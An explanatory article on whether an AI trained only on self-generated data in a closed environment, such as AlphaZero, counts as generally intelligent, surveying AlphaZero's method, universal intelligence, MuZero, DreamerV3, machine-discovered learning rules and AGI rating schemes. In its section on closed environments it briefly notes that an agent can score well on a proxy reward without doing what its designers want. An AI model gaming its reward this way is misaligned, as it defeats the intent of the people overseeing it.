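# Is an AI that can learn only from its own data in a closed environment generally intelligent?

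## The question, AlphaZero and what its terms mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI with abilities about as general as a human's. People who use the term disagree about what "general" requires, and the disagreement is hard to avoid when discussing AI systems that learn without human examples. Such a system acts inside a fixed setting, such as a board game, and trains on the data its own actions produce. The best-known case is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself, without seeing any games between humans. In each game it went on to beat a leading program of the time. Does a system like this have the kind of generality that AGI refers to, or could a more powerful descendant have it? The answer depends on what this kind of learning can achieve and on what exactly has to be general.

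Most of today's prominent AI systems acquired their abilities differently. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, starts by learning to predict an enormous quantity of human writing. David Silver, the lead author of the AlphaZero papers, regards such models as fundamentally limited because they rest on human knowledge, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. Silver left DeepMind to start a London company, Ineffable Intelligence, and is betting on AI that learns by trial and error, makes heavy use of simulations, and keeps learning for months or years instead of stopping after one round of training. The company was valued at $5 billion by September 2026, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. Its stated aim is to use the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs to build superintelligence,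 AI that surpasses humans in every meaningful way.

### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero is the third in a line of programs. The original AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned from a database of millions of moves by human players and then improved by playing itself (Lyre 2019, *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?*). AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games in 2017. AlphaZero then dropped the features specific to Go, so the same algorithm could also learn other board games. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Science*, December 2018) gives the full account of AlphaZero.

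*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), the preprint of that work, lists everything about the games that the designers supplied. They gave AlphaZero the rules, as code that computes the position after any legal move, recognises the end of a game and scores it. They also gave it an encoding of positions and moves as stacks of grids that match the shape of the board. Two further items were the typical number of legal moves in each game, which sets how much random variation to add while it explores, and a maximum game length, beyond which a game of chess or shogi counts as a draw. The list contains no openings, piece values or advice about strategy. A conventional chess engine such as Stockfish had all of these, tuned by hand over many years.

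AlphaZero uses a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes a position *s* and returns a list of probabilities **p** and a single number *v*. The list has one probability for every possible move and serves as a proposal about what to play. The encoding for chess has room for 4,672 moves. The number *v* estimates how the game will end for the player to move, where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and +1 a win. The weights start out random, so the proposals and estimates are worthless at first.

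AlphaZero looks ahead using Monte Carlo tree search instead of simply playing the move that the network rates highest. During training, the search runs 800 simulations for each move. Each simulation follows one line of play, and at every step it favours moves to which the network gives a high probability, that have led to good positions in earlier simulations, and that the search has rarely tried. At the end of the line, the network estimates who is winning, and that estimate is included in the averages for all the moves along the way. By the end, the search has visited some first moves far more often than others. The proportions of these visits, written **π**, are a second proposal about what to play.

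This second proposal is usually better than the network's own. Suppose the network gives a high probability to capturing a pawn with the queen. After a few simulations, the search finds that the opponent can take the queen, so the average for that move drops sharply and the remaining simulations explore other moves. The search can do this only because it has the rules, which determine what position follows from each move. The rules also determine who has won when a line of play reaches the end of the game, which is how correct information enters a loop that began with random numbers.

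AlphaZero then plays whole games in this way, with the same network on both sides. When a game ends, the rules give the result *z*, again −1, 0 or +1. Every position from the game is now a training example with two targets attached: the search's proportions **π** and the result *z*. Training adjusts the weights, which the formula writes as θ, to make the following quantity small:

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + *c*‖θ‖²

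The first term penalises wrong estimates of the result. If the network gave a position the value 0.2 and the player went on to lose, the penalty is (−1 − 0.2)², or 1.44. If the player won, it is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. The middle term, a sum over all moves *a* with a minus sign in front, is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's proportions. The last term discourages very large weights, a standard precaution against fitting the training examples too closely.

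So the network learns to propose, without searching, roughly what the search needed 800 simulations to find. The next games use the updated network, so their searches start from better proposals and the resulting proportions make better targets again. Learning by trial and error from a numerical reward is called *reinforcement learning*. When the opponent is a copy of the learner, it is also called *self-play*. One advantage of self-play is that the opponent is about as strong as the learner at every stage, from random moves to superhuman play.

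### Training time and playing strength

The table gives the published figures for each game.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | about 9 hours | about 12 hours | about 13 days |
| Self-play games | 44 million | 24 million | 140 million |
| First overtook | Stockfish, after 4 hours | Elmo, after 2 hours | the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, after 30 hours |
| Match after training | 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws against Stockfish | won 91.2% of games against Elmo | won 61% of games against AlphaGo Zero |

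Some accounts of AlphaZero give much lower training figures for Go because they use the 2017 preprint, which listed 21 million games in 34 hours. Yamashita (2019) compared the 2017 and 2018 versions in a message to a computer Go mailing list, *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, and found that only the Go entries in the training table had changed.

The training times in hours understate how much computing AlphaZero used. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to generate the games and another 16 to train the network. Nine hours of chess training on 5,000 chips is equivalent to about five years on a single chip, and the Go run to nearly 180 years. AlphaZero also played 44 million games of chess. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000, well under one per cent of that number.

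The match results are solid. Stockfish and Elmo were recent computer champions of chess and shogi, and each ran on the kind of hardware its programmers had designed it for. Stockfish examined about 60 million positions per second and AlphaZero about 60,000, so AlphaZero cannot have won by calculating more. Its network must have been much better at picking out the lines worth examining. The 61 per cent result in Go was against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for 700,000 steps, the same number as AlphaZero, and not against the version that DeepMind had trained for 3.1 million steps over forty days.

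Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game. The three copies shared the algorithm, the basic network design and nearly all the settings, but each started from random weights and learned its own. Plaat (2026) points out in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, that a trained shogi network cannot play Go well. The shogi network cannot even take a Go position as input, because it takes in 362 grids of nine squares by nine, while a Go position is encoded as 17 grids of nineteen by nineteen.

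### What makes an environment closed

AlphaZero learned in a *closed environment*, one that receives no new information from the outside world during learning. *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Schaul, 2024) describes this setting more carefully. A closed system changes over time and has no inputs or outputs. An agent inside the system also changes over time, but it has inputs and outputs. An observer outside the system assesses the agent's performance.

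The observer can watch the agent or test a copy of it on some tasks, but cannot feed the assessment back into the system, because the system would then not be closed. The agent therefore has to learn from a signal generated inside the system, which stands in for what the observer cares about. Schaul calls such a signal a proxy, and when it is a reward, it can be called a *proxy reward*.

AlphaZero fits this description well. The closed system is the set of computers that hold the rules, play the games and run the training. The agent is the network together with its search, and the proxy reward is the result of each self-play game. The observers were the researchers at DeepMind, who took trained copies out and played them against Stockfish. Those matches did not change the network's weights. In chess the proxy is about as good as a proxy can be, since the researchers wanted a program that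 wins and the rules define exactly what counts as a win. In other domains, an agent can score well on the proxy without doing what the researchers want. This is one reason Schaul lists good feedback as a condition for a closed system to be powerful, along with broad enough experience and sufficient resources.

A system can be closed without starting from nothing, so an argument about one of these properties may not apply to the other. Schaul allows for a closed system whose agent begins with a broad command of language, such as a model gets from internet text, and then receives no further information. AlphaZero was closed and also began with random weights.

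### Three ambiguities in the question

"The AI" in this question could mean the *trained system*, such as the finished network that plays chess, or the *learning method*, which is the combination of algorithm, search, network design and training loop that produced the chess network and can produce others. The name AlphaZero covers both. In the *Science* paper, Silver and colleagues trained "separate instances of AlphaZero", but they also describe AlphaZero as a "generic reinforcement learning and search algorithm". DeepMind's announcement of the results, *AlphaZero* (2018), by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, opens with "a single system" that mastered three games and ends with "a single algorithm" that can learn in a range of settings. "A single algorithm" is the accurate phrase, because no single trained network played all three games.

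The distinction between learner and player rarely comes up with people, because the same person learns chess and then plays it, and can take up Go next week without forgetting chess. The ordinary way of talking about intelligence developed to describe learners like this, so it is little help when the learner and the player are separate.

The learning method covers more games than any single system trained with it. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) applied it to altered versions of chess, generating 10,000 fast self-play games and 1,000 slower ones for each variant to compare how often the variants end decisively and what the pieces are worth in each. Silver and colleagues suggested that the method might be able to master any game of perfect information, in which nothing is hidden from the players. Lyre likewise calls AlphaZero "potentially generalizable" within a large domain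 of tasks, but places it a long way from AGI, in particular because its goal has to be specified for it. For each new game, somebody has to write down the rules, design the grids for the positions and moves, and start a new run, so it is safer to describe the method as one that people can set to learn many games.

"Can only learn from its own data" is ambiguous in another way. It may describe a permanent inability to use other data or just a training history. AlphaZero *has* learned only from its own games, but it does not follow that it *can* learn only from them. If the move a grandmaster chose replaced the search's proportions in the training formula, and the result of the grandmaster's game replaced *z*, the same training step would run on human data. The first AlphaGo learned from human moves in a similar way. AlphaZero's designers, who were interested in pure self-play, chose to restrict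 it to its own games. In the preprint, Silver and colleagues say they left out the standard techniques of chess engines, including opening books, even though some of these would probably have made the program stronger.

AlphaZero cannot learn from some kinds of data, however. Its chess network takes as input 119 eight-by-eight grids, which record the last eight positions, whose turn it is, the right to castle and a few counters. A database of grandmaster games can be converted to that format, but someone would have to redesign the network before it could learn from a chess manual or a photograph of a chessboard. The network's weights also stopped changing when training ended, so strictly speaking the program that beat Stockfish could not learn from anything, including its own games.

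If the system can never learn from outside data, the question is whether it could count as generally intelligent, however clever it became. If it simply hasn't done so yet, the closed environment may be only its starting point, and we would need to know how well it would do outside it.

The word "closed" is also imprecise. A closed environment takes in nothing from outside during learning, but it can contain any amount to begin with. Board games are among the smaller closed environments, even though they have a very large number of possible positions, which Plaat puts at about 10⁴⁷ for chess and 10⁷¹ for shogi. Everything that can happen in chess follows from a few pages of rules and concerns only chess.

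A rich simulation, such as a virtual world with weather, materials, tools and other agents, is closed in the same sense as a chessboard, provided that nobody adds to it during training. But its programmers had to decide how heavy objects are and what happens when they fall, and they presumably took the answers from the actual world. An agent that learned to build shelters there might well have learned something about real ones, because people put that information into the simulation before training started.

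A closed environment can also consist purely of computation or mathematics. Schaul describes an imaginary system whose agent reads and writes mathematical statements. The system also contains a stock of conjectures and a program that checks proofs, and the agent gets a reward for each new proof that passes the check. The agent can add its own lemmas to a growing collection. An observer stops the system when it produces a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved when Schaul wrote. The system has then produced something of great interest to outsiders without receiving any information from outside. The widest case is the space of all computer programs. A general-purpose programming language can express any process that a computer can carry out, so an AI that writes programs, runs them and learns from the output could in principle find any computable pattern, but it could not learn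 from inside the environment which of those patterns the outside world follows.

The question has so many readings that two people can easily give opposite answers without disagreeing. One person may say that an AI in a closed environment could not be generally intelligent, thinking of a chess network that will only ever be given chess. Another may say that it could, thinking of a learning method that explores the space of programs and produces systems that might later be used in the outside world.

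People may well disagree about the word "general", on which there are three main views. The first is that generality belongs to the learning method. On this view AlphaZero is general to some degree, because one algorithm learned three different games from random play. The second is that generality depends on how many things a trained system can do. AlphaZero then has almost none, since each of its networks plays only one game. The third is that generality depends on how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar tasks. AlphaZero does badly by this standard, because it needed at least 24 million games of self-play to learn each game and started from scratch each time.

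## The view that generality belongs to the learning method

People call humans generally intelligent largely because a newborn who knows no chess, Japanese or plumbing could learn any of them. A child raised on a remote island will learn to fish and not to lay pipes, but could have learned either. Those who hold that generality belongs to the learning method apply the same reasoning to AI. A closed environment limits what a system knows, but the method that trained it may still be able to learn almost anything.

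### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, gave this view its most exact form. Shane Legg later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter had already worked out a mathematical theory of an ideal learner. From the definitions of psychologists and AI researchers they drew a common core, which is an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this into a formula, in which the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E:

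Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The *universal intelligence* of an agent π is a number, written Υ(π). An environment μ sends the agent an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and the exchange repeats. The agent and the environment are each a rule that takes the whole history so far and gives probabilities for what comes next. How the agent works inside makes no difference, so π could be a program or a person pressing buttons.

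In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent repeatedly guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and earns a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins it should always guess one, which is right half the time. If the coins are heavily biased towards heads, an agent that keeps count will notice and switch to guessing two. Nobody explains the game to the agent. It has to discover the goal from the rewards, as a dog does from treats, so the goal is part of the environment.

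V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of agent π in environment μ. Legg and Hutter consider only environments where the total reward is at most 1, so V lies between 0 and 1. The set E contains all such environments whose probabilities a computer program could calculate, including chess and, as far as anyone knows, the physical universe.

K(μ), the complexity of the environment μ, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print it, while a long random string has no description much shorter than itself. Each environment's weight in the sum is 2^(−K(μ)), which halves with each extra bit of complexity. There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight, and Legg and Hutter give more weight to the simple ones, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest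 explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

Suppose there were only four environments, with complexities of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits. A specialist scores perfectly in one of the 3-bit environments and zero in the others. A general learner scores 0.9 in each of the four.

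| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | General learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 bit | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 |
| B | 2 bits | 0.25 | 0 | 0.9 |
| C | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0 | 0.9 |
| D | 3 bits | 0.125 | 1 | 0.9 |
| **Universal intelligence** | | | **0.125** | **0.9** |

The general learner never does as well as the specialist does in environment D, but scores about seven times as high overall. The gap is far larger for real games, which take many more bits to describe. If the shortest program for chess were 1,000 bits long, perfect chess would add only about 10⁻³⁰¹ to an agent's score.

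Legg and Hutter apply this reasoning to Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. They compare it with a very basic learner that keeps a table of which rewards followed which actions. The learner picks the action that looks best in the table nine times out of ten, and a random action otherwise. It would be hopeless at chess, but it ranks above Deep Blue because it can exploit simple patterns in a huge number of environments where Deep Blue would be useless.

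Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, is at the top of the scale. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis, gives each one the weight 2^(−K), updates these weights as evidence comes in, and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. Legg and Hutter cite proofs that AIXI's performance approaches the optimum in any environment where a general agent can achieve this. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment. But AIXI learns only from its own actions and what follows them, so by this measure an agent can have the highest possible general intelligence without any human data. This is the strongest theoretical argument for answering "yes".

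### Objections to the measure

The length of a program depends on the language in which it is written. In the toy example, environment D might take 1 bit to describe in a different language, and A might take 3. The specialist's score would then rise from 0.125 to 0.5, although its abilities had not changed. Legg and Hutter acknowledged the problem but expected it to matter little for highly intelligent agents and simple languages. But in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter showed that an unlucky choice of language can make even AIXI behave very badly, and they called the measure entirely subjective.

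*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The "no free lunch" theorems imply that no method beats any other on average if all possible problems count equally. Legg and Hutter reply that their measure, following Occam's razor, does not count problems equally. Anyone who rejects their weights needs another reason to think that one method can be better than another overall.

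The measure is also hard to use in practice. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes a test that generates environments as random programs in a very small language and averages an agent's rewards over them. The test can compare simple learning algorithms, but random programs are very unlike the problems people want AI to solve.

The most awkward result for the question of AGI is that the table-keeping learner ranks as more general than Deep Blue, though nobody would call the learner an AGI. A method can be general and still very weak, whereas the usual idea of AGI involves a comparison with humans. Legg and Hutter suspect that humans might not score especially well on the measure, because much of the brain is specialised for the human senses. The measure can therefore support the claim that a method is general, but it does not show whether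 the method is anywhere near as capable as a person.

### One method in many environments

Researchers can't test a learning method in every computable environment, but they can test it in many and record how much they have to change it for each one. Since AlphaZero, methods have needed less change from one environment to the next.

AlphaZero could look ahead only because its designers had programmed the rules of each game. Its successor MuZero, the subject of *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), learns a substitute for the rules. One part of its network converts an observation, such as an image of a Go board or an Atari screen, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. MuZero's search runs only on these hidden states. A second part of the network uses a hidden state and a possible action to predict the next hidden state and the reward. A third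 part proposes moves and estimates the outcome, much like AlphaZero's network.

Training brings MuZero's predictions closer to the rewards, results and search choices that occurred. Nobody specifies what the network's hidden states should represent, and they need not resemble a board as long as the predictions are accurate. MuZero was superhuman at chess, shogi and Go, and set a new standard on 57 Atari video games. Its designers still gave it the legal moves for the current position. They also chose different settings for the two kinds of game, such as 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari.

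With DreamerV3, the designers stopped adjusting the settings for each task. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which *Nature* published in 2025 under a slightly different title, reports that one fixed configuration worked on more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, simulated robot control and Minecraft. DreamerV3 learns a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. It compresses each observation into a short code and combines this with a running memory of earlier events. It uses both to predict the reward, whether the episode will continue, and the observation itself. DreamerV3 then practises on sequences of events that the world model predicts. One network, the actor, chooses the actions, and another, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow.

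Researchers usually have to retune a method for each task, partly because rewards vary so much in size. DreamerV3 deals with this by compressing large numbers. It replaces a number x with ln(1 + |x|) and keeps the original sign. A reward of 1 becomes about 0.7 and a reward of 10,000 becomes about 9.2, so the same settings can work for both. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits this and other techniques with making DreamerV3's settings independent of the domain.

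DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human demonstrations. To do this, a player has to gather wood, make tools, mine stone and iron, make better tools and then dig deep underground. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) notes that DreamerV3 succeeds only occasionally, possibly because its long-term memory is poor. As with AlphaZero, one method produced many separate systems. DreamerV3's designers left for future research the task of building a single world model that works across domains.

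MuZero and DreamerV3 still learn by rules that people invented. A *learning rule* determines how a system changes its weights in response to experience, as the training formula does in AlphaZero. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), also published in *Nature*, describes a learning rule found by a machine. The rule was a neural network, and many agents learned by it in many environments. An outer training process then adjusted the rule so that agents using it would earn more reward. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier rule found this way using only toy environments. Agents that used it could learn Atari games with some success.

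The 2025 version did much better. One rule, Disco57, came from training on the 57 Atari games and scored 13.86 on them, higher than any earlier rule designed by people, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). On this scale, 0 is random play and 1 is a human reference score, and the figure is an average that excludes the highest and lowest quarters of the results. Disco57 also worked on three benchmarks that were not used to discover it: ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels; Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft; and NetHack, a very difficult dungeon game. A second rule, Disco103, came from a more varied set of 103 environments and was stronger still. Oh and colleagues found that the agents had learned to make a new kind of prediction, which tracked upcoming events such as large rewards.

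The Disco57 result is the best experimental evidence for this view. Agents in NetHack started with no skills from Atari, only a way of learning, which is what should carry over if generality belongs to the method.

None of these experiments measured universal intelligence, however. The environments were mostly games, and people had designed them to be learnable and to give clear rewards. Researchers also usually report how well a system performs after a lot of training, whereas Legg and Hutter count rewards from the first action. In one of their examples, the agent earns a reward whenever it switches between two actions, and the reward halves each turn. An agent that took ten turns to learn this would have missed more than 99 per cent of the available reward. A method that needs millions of games to become good would score almost nothing in that environment, and could do well only in environments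 that give most of their reward late.

### Silver's case for learning from experience

David Silver has long argued that experience and reward are all that an AI needs. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that all the abilities associated with intelligence could arise from maximising reward. In their example, a squirrel trying to avoid hunger has to recognise nuts, climb trees, remember where it buried its food and deal with other squirrels. It doesn't need a separate goal for each ability, because all of them help it eat. Similarly, AlphaZero learned about openings and endgames because this helped it win.

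"Reward is enough" suggests that general intelligence could also come from maximising a single reward in a single complex environment. If that is right, a chessboard is inadequate because it is too simple, and confinement to one environment need not prevent generality. The paper offers this as a hypothesis and does not say how much experience an agent would need. The squirrel in its example is also the product of a long evolution, so the example does not show that one agent could learn everything from scratch within a reasonable time.

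Silver and Sutton developed the argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They predicted that AI agents would gain superhuman abilities by learning mainly from experience, and that experience would eventually matter far more than the human data used to train today's systems, as The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round* reports. Their agents would learn continuously over long periods and get rewards based on measurable effects of their actions. A health assistant's rewards, for example, might be based on its user's heart rate and sleep.

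That assistant is not in a closed environment, because its data comes from a real person's body. Silver and Sutton contrast the closed problems of simulation, which have precise rewards, with the open-ended problems of reality, and say that agents such as AlphaZero did not progress from the first to the second. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* therefore supports learning without human examples much more than it supports learning without outside data.

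Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is pursuing this approach. It aims to build a "superlearner" that would discover all knowledge from its own experience, "from elementary motor skills through to profound intellectual breakthroughs", according to Sequoia Capital's *Ineffable Intelligence*. The superlearner would use no human data. Silver calls such data a fossil fuel, according to FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?* He has told NVIDIA that researchers have largely solved "the easier problem of AI", building systems that know what humans already know.

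Kahn reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, the largest first funding round in Europe, and that Junhyuk Oh, who led the work on machine-discovered learning rules, has joined to run its reinforcement learning. The British government's investment fund, Sovereign AI (2026), has provided money and offers access to the country's largest AI supercomputers. Google Cloud supplies further computing power, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*.

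By 14 November 2026 the company had published no paper, benchmark score or demonstration, according to FutureSearch's *When will Ineffable Intelligence publish its first public technical artifact* (2026). In a podcast interview the previous month, Silver predicted "strong evidence within a year" and said the company intended to share its science. A new laboratory may well need a year or two before it can publish anything, so the lack of publications is not evidence against Silver's thesis. But the experimental evidence for the thesis still comes from earlier work, most of it from DeepMind.

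### The engineers' share

Before any of these methods can learn something new, someone has to choose the problem, connect the method to it and decide what to reward. In the Minecraft experiments, DreamerV3 received a reward for each of twelve milestones, from collecting a log to collecting the diamond. The rewards identified the steps toward the diamond but not how to carry them out. *DreamerV3 for Traffic Signal Control* (2025) describes a more practical application, for which the researchers tuned the algorithm's settings, although a fixed configuration had been enough for the original 150 tasks.

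Suppose a hospital wants to use such a method to schedule its operations. An engineer would have to build a simulation of the hospital, decide which information the system receives, and work out how many cancelled hip replacements are as bad as one delayed emergency. A team of good engineers with AlphaZero could handle a great many problems this way, but part of that generality would belong to the engineers. Legg and Hutter's formula can't separate the engineers' contribution from the learning method's, because it takes every environment and its rewards as given.

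Advocates can reply that humans do not start from nothing either. Evolution gave people eyes, hands, hunger and curiosity, and few people think this makes human intelligence less general. They can also point out that engineers have had to supply less over time. AlphaZero needed the rules and a special encoding for each game, MuZero could learn Atari games from the screen, DreamerV3 used the same settings for all its tasks, and Disco57 used a learning rule that people did not design.

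The reply is convincing about the interface and the settings. The same pixel input and button controls worked for dozens of Atari games, and a camera and a robot body might work for many physical tasks. The reply is less convincing about rewards. Atari games have scores because their designers wanted to entertain people, and most problems outside games have no such score. The progress from AlphaZero to Disco57 has done little to reduce the work of defining rewards.

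### A learner confined to one environment

Legg and Hutter's agent has to cope with whatever environment it meets, but a learner in a closed environment meets only one. In the toy example, suppose the method trains a separate system in each of the four environments, and each system's weights stop changing after training. Each system earns 0.9 in its own environment and nothing in the others. Their scores are 0.45, 0.225, 0.1125 and 0.1125, which add up to the method's 0.9, but no system gets more than half of that total. If the method only ever runs in environment D, the one system that exists scores 0.1125, and the rest of the method's 0.9 comes from systems it could have trained but didn't.

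Advocates of the view would answer that this calculation is about the finished systems, but the learner is what matters. An agent's universal intelligence depends on what it would do in each environment, not on which one it is in. An agent that scores 0.9 keeps that score even if someone locks it in environment D, just as the child on the island could still become a plumber.

This answer is correct for an agent that starts afresh in each environment, as the formula assumes. But an agent that has spent years in one environment may have become better at learning or less adaptable by the time it leaves, and if its weights no longer change, it can't learn at all. The analogy with the child works only for a system that can keep learning outside that environment.

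*Reward is enough* suggests a better reply with its idea of a single complex environment. Suppose each run of an environment is A, B, C or D, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and the agent is not told which. The specialist's expected reward there is 0.125 and the general learner's is 0.9, the same as their universal intelligence scores. An agent could spend its whole existence in this one closed environment and would still have to be general to do well.

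So a closed environment can demand as much generality as its builders put into it. Chess demands very little, but a simulation with thousands of different problems might demand a great deal. Ineffable seems to be pursuing such a simulation. Huang and Lin, writing for its investor Sequoia in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, say that the superlearner will have no pre-training and will learn in a world built to teach it. In September 2026 the company was advertising for a "Simulated Universes Engineer", according to FutureSearch. But Sutton, Silver's co-author, doubts that any simulator can come close to the complexity of the actual world, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

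## The view that generality is breadth of ability

People who hold that generality is breadth of ability judge an AI by what it can already do. A child who grew up on a remote island could have learned plumbing, but can't fix a neighbour's burst pipe without having learned it. Likewise, on this view, a system that learned only from its own data is an AGI if and only if it can do most of the intellectual tasks that people do, however many other things its learning method might have taught it.

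This view fits the main reasons for caring about AGI. Whether an AI could replace an accountant, speed up medical research or help someone build a weapon depends on what the trained system can do. The view also fits the term's history. Mark Gubrud, who first used it in 1997, meant systems that could be used in almost any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, who helped popularise the term from 2001, described a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Both definitions appear in Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. Legg co-authored both that paper and the universal intelligence measure, so the two views do not come from opposing groups of researchers.

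Supporters can add that many things have the potential for intelligence without being intelligent. A laptop could run any AI program that fits in its memory, but it isn't intelligent without one. Similarly, AlphaZero's algorithm can't play chess before training. Defenders of the learning method will answer that somebody has to write the laptop's program, whereas AlphaZero's algorithm finds the network's weights by itself. This real difference makes the algorithm an excellent way to produce chess players, but it still can't play chess itself until it has been trained.

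### The Levels of AGI scheme

Morris and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, rate AI systems on performance and generality. *Performance* is how well a system does a task compared with people. *Generality* is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. The scheme has only two grades of generality. A narrow system does a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and a general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

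| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | human workers hired online |
| 1: Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | none |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
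| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaZero, AlphaFold, Stockfish | none |

The percentiles refer to people who have the skill, so a system's chess is compared with that of chess players and its English with that of fluent speakers. A system must reach a given level on most cognitive tasks to get a general rating at that level. Morris and colleagues suggest that "Competent AGI" comes closest to what most people have meant by AGI.

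AlphaZero is one level above AlphaGo because it plays better. Both are classed as narrow, even though AlphaZero learned three games instead of one, because three board games are still a clearly defined set of tasks. ChatGPT is classed as general because it could attempt so many kinds of task, although in 2023 it was unreliable at arithmetic and often got its facts wrong.

AlphaZero is in the same cell as AlphaFold, which learned to predict the shapes of proteins from structures that scientists had measured in laboratories, and Stockfish, which long relied on its programmers' knowledge of chess. The scheme groups the three despite their very different origins because its first principle is to look at capabilities and ignore the processes behind them. By that principle, an AGI need not think as humans do, be conscious or resemble a brain.

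On this view, training on self-generated data neither qualifies nor disqualifies a system as an AGI. If two systems do equally well on every test, either both are AGIs or neither is, even if one learned from the internet and the other from its own experiments in a simulation. The closed environment may still explain why a system fails, since some abilities may be impossible to acquire without outside data. But this is a prediction about what training can achieve, and a system trained without outside data would refute it by doing well enough on tests of those abilities.

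Morris and colleagues reason in the same way about robot bodies. They don't include having a body in their definition of AGI, even though some cognitive tasks may require experience of the physical world, which would make a body essential to some routes to AGI.

Even on the breadth view, a very long list of fixed skills would not be enough. A general system must also be able to learn new skills, because nobody can prepare it in advance for every use. Proponents of this view also want it to know when to ask for help. A trained AlphaZero network fails the learning requirement, however many games it can play, because its weights no longer change.

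The scheme does not include a test. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks to use and what share of them a system must pass, though they expect that share to be very high and below 100 per cent. Showing that a system is *not* an AGI is much easier, since one only has to find things that people can typically do and the system can't, such as reading a bus timetable in the case of AlphaZero.

### A test with ten domains

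*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a definition that can be used to give an AI a numerical score. It defines an AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. To turn this into a list of abilities, the paper uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists built the theory by giving many people a wide range of tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well. Each group suggests a broad ability, such as short-term memory or reasoning about unfamiliar problems.

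Hendrycks and colleagues adapted these abilities into ten domains, each worth 10 per cent of an "AGI score", and a system that scores 100 per cent counts as AGI. They divided every domain into smaller abilities and described tests for them, often with a pass mark. For example, a system gets 2 per cent for deduction if it reaches the human level on a certain logic test, which is 86 per cent of the questions answered correctly.

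The table gives the published scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. The last column gives estimated scores for AlphaZero. Where there is a range, the lower figure follows the rules strictly and the higher one is very generous.

| Domain (10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | AlphaZero (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | describe the end of the Cold War | 8 | 9 | 0 |
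| Reading and writing | find the typing errors in a document | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Mathematics | work out how many pens Janet has | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | plan a trip to three cities | 0 | 7 | 0–1 |
| Working memory | reverse a list after adding a number | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Long-term memory storage | recall a story two days later | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | list uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 | 0 |
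| Visual processing | say what is missing from a picture | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Auditory processing | transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 | 0 |
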